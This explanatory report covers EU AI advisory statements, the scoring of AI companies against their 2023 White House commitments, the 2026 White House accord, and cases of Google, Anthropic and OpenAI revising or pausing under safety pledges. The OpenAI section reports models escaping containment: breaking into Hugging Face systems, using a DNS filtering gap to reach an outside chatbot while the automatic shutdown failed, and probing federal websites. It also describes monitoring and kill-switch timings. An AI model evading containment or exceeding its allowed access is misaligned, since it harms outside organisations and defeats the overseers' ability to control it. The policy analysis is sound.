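The European Commission's chief scientific advisors usually begin with a request from the Commissioners. *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, by the federation of European academies, ALLEA, describes how a consortium called SAPEA gathers expertise from more than 100 institutions and provides the evidence the advisors use to write their guidance. For example, the Commissioners asked for advice on AI in science in July 2023. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial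 intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) reviewed the evidence, and the advisors completed their own opinion in March 2024.

The ethics group works in a similar way, but can also start work on its own initiative. Its secretariat defines the task, a support body gathers knowledge, and the members consider the material and draft recommendations.

Members of an official expert panel negotiate over wording and can ask for a sentence to be qualified or strengthened. They know who proposed each change, so seniority and persistence can affect the result, which a Delphi study tries to prevent. The panels can also be small. Seven people wrote *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (2025), the chief scientific advisors' statement on AI in emergencies by Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues.

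### The European statement of November 2026

*When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from the American non-profit DG Humana, reports that the two groups published a joint statement on governing AI on 16 November 2026, and that the Commission's news page called this unusual. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice".

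One reason the two groups give is that AI systems are becoming more capable and acting more independently. Another is that these systems are spreading through government, business, essential services and critical infrastructure, so societies increasingly depend on them. The groups also consider AI exceptional in how fast it develops and how many parts of life it affects, and they worry about Europe's dependence on companies and other actors outside Europe.

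They make four main recommendations:

- Keep existing legislation strong, enforce the AI Act and other EU rules, and update regulation as the technology changes.
- Match the pace of development and deployment to the danger. Lower-risk uses may advance faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards.
- Build Europe's capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.
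- Develop a system for learning about safety, with continuous monitoring, reports of incidents and near misses, and international co-operation.

European officials had recently sounded much more confident. In early October, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported that the EU considered the AI Act powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines or bans. Three days later, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the existing rules adequate to handle rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

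Like the officials, the advisers consider EU legislation ambitious and want the Commission to enforce it. They differ mainly in thinking that enforcing today's rules will not be enough unless the rules keep changing and Europe can test AI systems for itself. Their advice does not bind the Commission. An earlier opinion, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's official position.

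The EU ethics advisers' phrase about guard rails does not single out ethics frameworks, so it does not amount to declaring principles a failure. The advisers still say that policy must protect human agency, fundamental rights and democratic accountability, but nearly everything they recommend concerns laws, tests, inspectors and records of failure. This suggests that they look to principles for the aims of policy and mainly to institutions for achieving them.

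Some of the recommendations are as vague as the principles. The summary calls for stronger oversight of highly autonomous systems but does not specify how autonomous a system must be or who decides. DG Humana asks whose agency the advisers want to protect, and gives the invented example of a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds each. The clerk may change any applicant's position but cannot see how the program reached its result. A housing office could call this human oversight, although it gives the applicants very little protection.

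### An agreed text compared with a spread of answers

Agreement on a text can hide large differences of opinion. Imagine a panel of seven whose members put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 per cent. All seven could sign a sentence calling for stronger tests of highly autonomous systems, but only three could sign one saying that the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. The panel would probably publish only the sentence about tests, and readers would not learn that one member's estimate was sixty times another's. A Delphi study of the same seven people would report a mean of 18 per cent, a median of 10 per cent and a range of 1 to 60 per cent.

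A Delphi study is therefore better for finding out what experts disagree about and by how much. But its organisers can report a spread of answers without anyone deciding how to respond. Members of a panel have to settle on advice and put their names to it. They may also notice that two recommendations conflict, which people who rate each risk separately can easily miss. The European advisers considered both faster progress for low-risk uses and stronger safeguards for dangerous ones, whereas Saeri and colleagues did not examine the costs or side effects of mitigations.

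Experts can also produce a shared document without full agreement. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group, states that it is not a consensus document. An editor was responsible for resolving disagreements about its content, and contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. This approach can preserve firm recommendations that a committee would have weakened, but readers cannot tell how many contributors support each one.

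Warnings from several expert bodies are more persuasive if the bodies reached them separately. A United Nations panel also warned that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. However, the pool of specialists is small. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës as chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, which is separate from the two groups behind the November statement. Both also co-wrote the Delphi study. This overlap is not improper, since governments and researchers both want people who know the subject. But when a government receives the same warning from a survey and from its own advisers, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

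## Scoring companies against their public commitments

The experts in the Delphi study held AI developers largely responsible for reducing the risks, but their ratings do not measure what developers do. Researchers can compare a company's specific public promises with its published record. The most detailed comparison covers promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting children. Eight more companies made the same commitments that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They faced no penalty for breaking them, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them.

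### How a promise becomes a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. A company got 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it met it, and 0 if it had not. The study counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

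The four researchers first collected each company's main documents on its AI models, then used an AI search service to look for more. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. When the two disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a final score.

The commitment to protect model weights shows how this worked. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers split the commitment into three indicators and scored Anthropic as follows:

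- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? Yes. Anthropic described several measures, including controls that require two people to act together.
- Does it have a programme to detect threats from its own staff? Yes. Its safety policy mentioned one.
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? No. The policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights.

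Anthropic therefore scored two out of three on this commitment, or 67 per cent. A third "yes" would have raised its total from 24 out of 30 (80 per cent) to 25 (83.3 per cent), level with OpenAI in first place. If Anthropic already restricted access in this way, it could have gained the point by adding a sentence to its policy, without making the weights any safer.

### What the 16 companies scored

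The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the evidence cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
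|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do and how safe they are | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society, including privacy and child safety | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour) | 3 | 35% |
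| Using AI on problems such as climate change, and educating the public | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The study's abstract reports a score of 17 per cent for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. The detailed score sheet shows 23 per cent and ten zeros because the software company Palantir receives credit there for all three indicators. The study's introduction, however, lists Palantir among the zeros. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall average, but it changes Palantir's total from 36.7 to 46.7 per cent. Either way, most signatories had published no evidence that they were keeping this promise, one of the most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

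Some points were easy to earn. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. All 16 companies also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

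The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules. The forum exists to share information, so membership alone could earn a company two points (6.7 percentage points). Most of the gap remains without those points. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the first seven signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

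### How the scoring rules affect the totals

Different reasonable scoring rules would have produced different totals. The commitment to public reporting has seven indicators and the commitment to rewarding outsiders has two, so a company gains more from thorough documentation than from a good reward scheme. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall from 53 to 49 per cent, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

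The high average for marking AI-made content is misleading because eight of the 16 companies received full marks even though they made no models that produce audio or images. Without these cases, the companies would have earned 224 of 448 possible points, or 50 per cent. On other commitments, companies lost points when the commitment did not fit their business. For example, several signatories that mainly use other developers' models lost points for publishing nothing about how they guard model weights.

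Vague promises also left the scorers a lot of discretion. The two initial scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent. Chance would have produced agreement about half the time, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.51, well below the 0.81 the labellers achieved in *Ethics by Configuration*. On average, the two scorers disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators, which are worth 24 percentage points. Discussion resolved every disagreement, but another team could reasonably have resolved some of them differently. A gap of three or four points between two companies therefore means very little, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scorer disagreement to explain.

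The promise to "protect children" was especially hard to score. Meta got the point because it worked with two organisations that combat child sexual abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of such abuse. The researchers credited a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. This was at least consistent, but it means a company can earn a point despite a worse overall record on the issue.

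### Silence as evidence

The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Under the other seven, a company could have kept its promise in private and still scored zero. If 70 per cent of the companies protected their model weights as promised and a third of those described what they did, the average score would be about 23 per cent. It would be the same if only 23 per cent had kept the promise and all of them had described what they did.

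A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against spies and thieves in detail, but little reason to hide a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because the scheme works only if outsiders know about it. The eight companies that scored zero for rewarding outsiders therefore probably had no adequate scheme. For each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so even there the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

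The rule against using press reports and leaks treats companies equally, since each controls its own evidence. But it lets a company improve its score by writing more about itself, and excludes the sources most likely to reveal a broken promise. The scores are best understood as measures of documented compliance, which may be higher or lower than actual compliance.

### Whether the promises changed anything

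A company can keep a promise by continuing to do what it already did. For example, Adobe earned a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes labels showing where digital content came from. Adobe formed it in 2019, four years before signing the commitments. The researchers' automated search also covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed.

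To estimate the effect of the promises, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Nobody has made this comparison. As a made-up example, suppose the signatories' scores rose from 35 to 53 per cent while the other companies' scores rose from 30 to 45. The promises could then account for only about 3 points of the signatories' 18-point gain, because the others gained 15 points without signing. Even a real difference might partly reflect better publicity.

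The scores are even further from measuring harm. An indicator can show that a company asked outside experts to attack its model, but not what the experts found, whether the company fixed it or whether anyone was safer as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores and were the only companies to get full marks for red-teaming. In 2026 both disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so a high score does not rule out the kind of failure that matters most for advanced automation. The red-teaming may still have been useful, because these companies build some of the most capable models and run many tests, which gives them more opportunities for such incidents and makes them more likely to notice them.

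The scores are also old. They describe companies' documents at the end of 2024, and every leading developer has since replaced the models it was selling then.

### How other scorers compare

The journalist Melissa Heikkilä assessed the same commitments for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed. She asked those companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and public reporting.

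Wang and colleagues say the two sets of findings largely agree. The findings differ somewhat on red-teaming, which was among the lowest-scoring commitments in the later study. The choice of companies explains part of this difference, since the seven original signatories averaged 57 per cent on red-teaming, against 35 per cent for all 16. It does not explain the difference on public reporting, where the same seven averaged about 75 per cent. Any adequate document could earn a point in the later study, whereas Heikkilä relied on brief replies from the companies and comments from outside researchers.

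Scorers have also examined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the summit. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The assessment uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established risk management principles, and covers how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and organise responsibility for them.

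Stelling and colleagues used this method to assess what the frameworks commit companies to do, whereas Wang and colleagues based the White House scores on evidence that companies had done what they promised. A company could do well on the first measure with an excellent plan that nobody follows, or on the second by promising little and keeping its word, so neither score is much use without the other.

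The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, also voluntary, contains 11 commitments, but scoring companies against it is harder. Companies signed the White House commitments individually but have not done so with the G7 code, so it is less clear who has promised what.

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to score AI companies. These attempts repeatedly found that companies differed considerably, and that a lack of information about internal practices limited what the scorers could conclude. The agreement on the second point is hardly independent confirmation that companies behave badly, since most scorers had to work from the same public documents.

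Scores may still be useful if they lead people to put pressure on companies. One index has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen (2024) studied the index using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. That makes the index useful to campaigners but is not evidence that users suffered less harm.

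### Three recommendations for better promises

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments:

1. Make them precise. Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
2. Fit them to the company. A firm that trains models and a firm that builds products from other people's models should not make identical promises.
3. Let the public verify them. For example, each company could publish a report after six months explaining what it had done about each commitment, and what it would not have done otherwise.

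These suggestions are practical, and companies and governments have already tried parts of them. In 2024 the White House obtained separate commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they run. Anthropic has published a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page saves outsiders a lot of searching, but the company still chooses what to include.

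The third recommendation has the widest consequences. Outsiders who can see the evidence can at least argue about what a vague promise should mean, but if they can't check a promise, they have to rely on the company's honesty, however precise the wording. The request to explain what would not have happened without the promises is the hardest to satisfy, because a company has a strong incentive to credit them with work it had already planned.

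### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises at the White House. The text is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, not only machines that surpass people, because President Trump prefers that term.

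The accord followed several incidents in which AI models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text starts from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It then sets out "four layers of controls and audits". An outsider could turn part of each layer into an indicator, but each layer also leaves an important decision to the company.

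| Layer | A possible indicator | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use | Does the company monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers at both stages? | Which result should stop training or release |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Has the company given a named team this job? | Whether the team can delay a release |
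| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Has the company appointed one? | What the auditor may see, and how often |
| An independent committee of the board | Does the committee receive the auditor's reports? | What happens if managers do not fix a problem |

The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about who should check whom. Anyone with access to a company's records could check whether it has an auditor or a board committee. The accord is much less precise about what counts as safe. Under the first layer, companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The goal is clear, but the text does not specify how rare such incidents must be or how a company should show before release that it has met it. The reported terms also set no deadline.

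The 2023 scores suggest that the second layer may be the hardest to put into practice. Five of the six signatories took part in that exercise (xAI did not), and all five had published evidence of internal and external red-teaming. Only Google had shown that it gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or authority. Ethics staff at technology companies have described the same weakness in interviews, saying they could test and advise but not stop a launch. A company could meet the accord's wording by appointing a team to report problems and then overruling it.

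The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments fit theirs. It concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models and leaves out software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, for which some of the earlier promises made little sense. But it gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same four duties as OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the six highest scorers on the earlier commitments, did not sign.

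The auditor is a real improvement over 2023, when companies promised no independent check on whether they kept their word. Its value will depend on access. An auditor who sees only published documents could do little more than Wang and colleagues did, while one who can examine unreleased models, security records and the reasons for release decisions could find out whether the controls work. The third layer requires somebody to do roughly this kind of examination, which may be difficult. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and get into these models because they were so complex, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

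Under the four layers, the auditor reports its findings to the board, and the company does not have to publish them. Yet the accord promises that the checks will give customers and the public confidence. A public summary of each audit would make that claim easier to accept. If the signatories followed the recommendation on six-month reports, each would publish its first by 29 March 2027.

Publication would also help with the problem of racing, because each company could see whether its rivals were being careful. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which may build some trust. But if a report went only to OpenAI's board, Anthropic could not use it to check whether OpenAI had rushed.

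### What supporters and critics made of the accord

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It is therefore a voluntary commitment by the usual definition, though breaking it might embarrass a company more than usual because its chief executive signed it beside the president.

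Supporters disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as having achieved its aim, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, each described it as a start. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

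The main criticism is that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) at the Brookings Institution, another think tank, argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. The scoring of the 2023 commitments supports this criticism. Because those commitments did not define adequate compliance, companies could claim success on their own terms. Meta, for example, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the scorers required more than public disclosure. The accord's external auditor could limit this freedom, but only if the company doesn't also decide what the auditor examines.

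Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the voluntary approach more completely. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harms. The 2023 scores do not measure harm, so they cannot show whether he is right. They do support a weaker version of his argument, since most signatories gave no public evidence of keeping many of their promises.

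Two weeks before the accord, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had written in an open letter that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or to stop advanced models from evading human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He welcomed voluntary action, along with Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development, but wanted governments to act as well.

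Türk asked the countries that host frontier developers to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do and to require checks on how those systems affect human rights. The accord partly meets the second request, but it leaves verification to auditors whom the companies appoint rather than to governments. Its four layers do not require companies to report incidents to a public authority, and they focus on dangerous capabilities and loss of control rather than privacy, work or discrimination. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still do little about many of the harms that concern Türk.

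The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into "laws or regulations" might eventually make sense. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and a lack of consensus had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The companies that signed in 2023 also described their promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later the White House again chose a voluntary text.

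## Case histories of principles that became costly to keep

Ratings of company conduct mostly cover promises that are easy to keep. A harder test comes when keeping a promise could lose a company a market or its lead over a rival. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced such a test in public.

### What a few cases can show

A case history can show that something is possible and how it came about. If one company deletes a pledge when a market opens up and another stops its most advanced training runs after an accident, the cases show that companies can do either of these things, but not how often they do.

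Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies break promises that become costly to keep, because journalists don't pick cases at random. Suppose 100 promises become costly, and companies keep 80 and break 20. If the press reports 15 of the broken promises and 4 of the kept ones, then 15 of the 19 well-known cases (79 per cent) are broken promises, although companies broke only 20 per cent overall. The bias can also run the other way, since a company may announce its sacrifices and break other promises unnoticed.

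Four questions make the cases easier to compare: what the company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, what it did, and what changed as a result. The last is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened if the company had acted differently.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 the public learned that Google had a contract with the US Department of Defense, called Project Maven, to apply AI to drone images. After an outcry, Google did not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, according to a statement by the American privacy group EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). The principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law (Tiku and De Vynck,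 *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

Google's flat prohibition was unusual for an ethics framework, but it covered less than its reputation suggested. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes the wording. The ban on weapons extended to other technologies only if their main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". An army could use a general cloud service to choose targets without that being the service's main purpose. The ban on surveillance applied only to surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, which Google did not list.

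To keep its pledge, Google had to turn away some government work. In October 2018, it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. So the principles probably influenced at least one expensive decision, though Google might have lost the contract anyway.

Google's website still listed the four exclusions on 30 January 2025, but the company removed them on 4 February. In a blog post that day, it argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* describes the reason as a need to support democracies' national security. Critics suspected commercial motives. Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed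 Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* pointed to lucrative contracts for weapons and police surveillance tools. The change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*), timing that fits either explanation.

The security argument gives some reason to supply armed forces under strict conditions. If a democratic government is going to buy military AI anyway, a careful supplier's refusal may only pass the work to a less careful one. But the argument does not explain why Google also had to remove its exclusion of technologies likely to cause overall harm.

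The revision removed a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months, and allowed Google to consider work it had previously ruled out. The deletion alone does not show that the company took on such work or that anyone was harmed by it. But employees lost a clear public commitment they could hold the company to, as they had tried to do over its contracts with the Israeli government.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

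Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The commitment was much more specific than a principle such as "AI should be safe" because it named both a condition and an action.

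A pause could also have been very expensive, because it would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took, while other companies kept training models.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions between October 2024 and May 2025, and GovAI reports that these kept the main elements of the original. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

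Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this did not happen. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

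This is the predicament of the careful company in the earlier example of two competitors, which gets nothing if its rival rushes. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and such a promise has to withstand competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and the rope would have been useless if he could have untied himself at that point.

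Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far. Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, it announced the change openly, and it has carried out some duties in the new version. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties (schemes that reward outsiders for finding flaws). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and this kind of work does not require it to hold back a model.

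The 2023 policy may also have had effects that outlast the promise to pause, because legislatures can keep an idea after the company that proposed it has abandoned it. GovAI reports that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The research threshold and the six-week delay

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend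 must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The company's public position changed within about two weeks. On 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

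Relying on expectations is sensible, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But it leaves a good deal to judgement, even when the threshold is a number, and makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that the company had passed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind its November decision for readers to make a similar calculation.

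Meeting the threshold leads mainly to more scrutiny. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and systematically test its models' alignment. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months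 apart". If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay could use up half of Anthropic's lead.

The announcement went further than some readers had expected from Anthropic's prospectus. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The main reason for the small effect is probably that Anthropic's other research continues, so the run that starts in January can use better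 methods than one started in November.

Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities, a less dramatic measure that could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

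These figures measure only postponement, which was not the main purpose of the six-week delay. The delay could be worth far more than three days if better security prevents someone from stealing the model, or it could achieve almost nothing if the improvements are slight. Either way, the 2023 promise to pause had little to do with the result, because Anthropic had withdrawn it nine months earlier. The delay shows that a company's leaders may choose restraint without a rule that requires it, but outsiders cannot count on them to do so again.

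### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even during development. OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient, since an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

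Two developments put this requirement under pressure in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

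These precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that matches internet names to addresses) and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

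OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start again. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Continuing would have hurt the company too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, and that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. President Trump, however, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

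The pause lasted only 11 days, but OpenAI changed its rules during and after it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer allow frontier models to access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

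In November OpenAI brought its rules together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find gaps first. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

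This is much more specific than the OECD's provision for overriding AI systems "as appropriate". It would also have helped in September, when the model ran for about 168 minutes after it began to misbehave, though less than the figure of 35 seconds suggests. If the person who acknowledged the alarm had immediately stopped the model with the new system, it would still have run for nearly 19 minutes, almost all of that before anyone had looked at the alarm. A model can do a lot of damage in that time, so detecting problems sooner now matters more than making the switch faster.

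OpenAI wrote these rules only after failures that had already affected other organisations, much as medicine revised its ethics after scandals.

### Attempts at joint restraint

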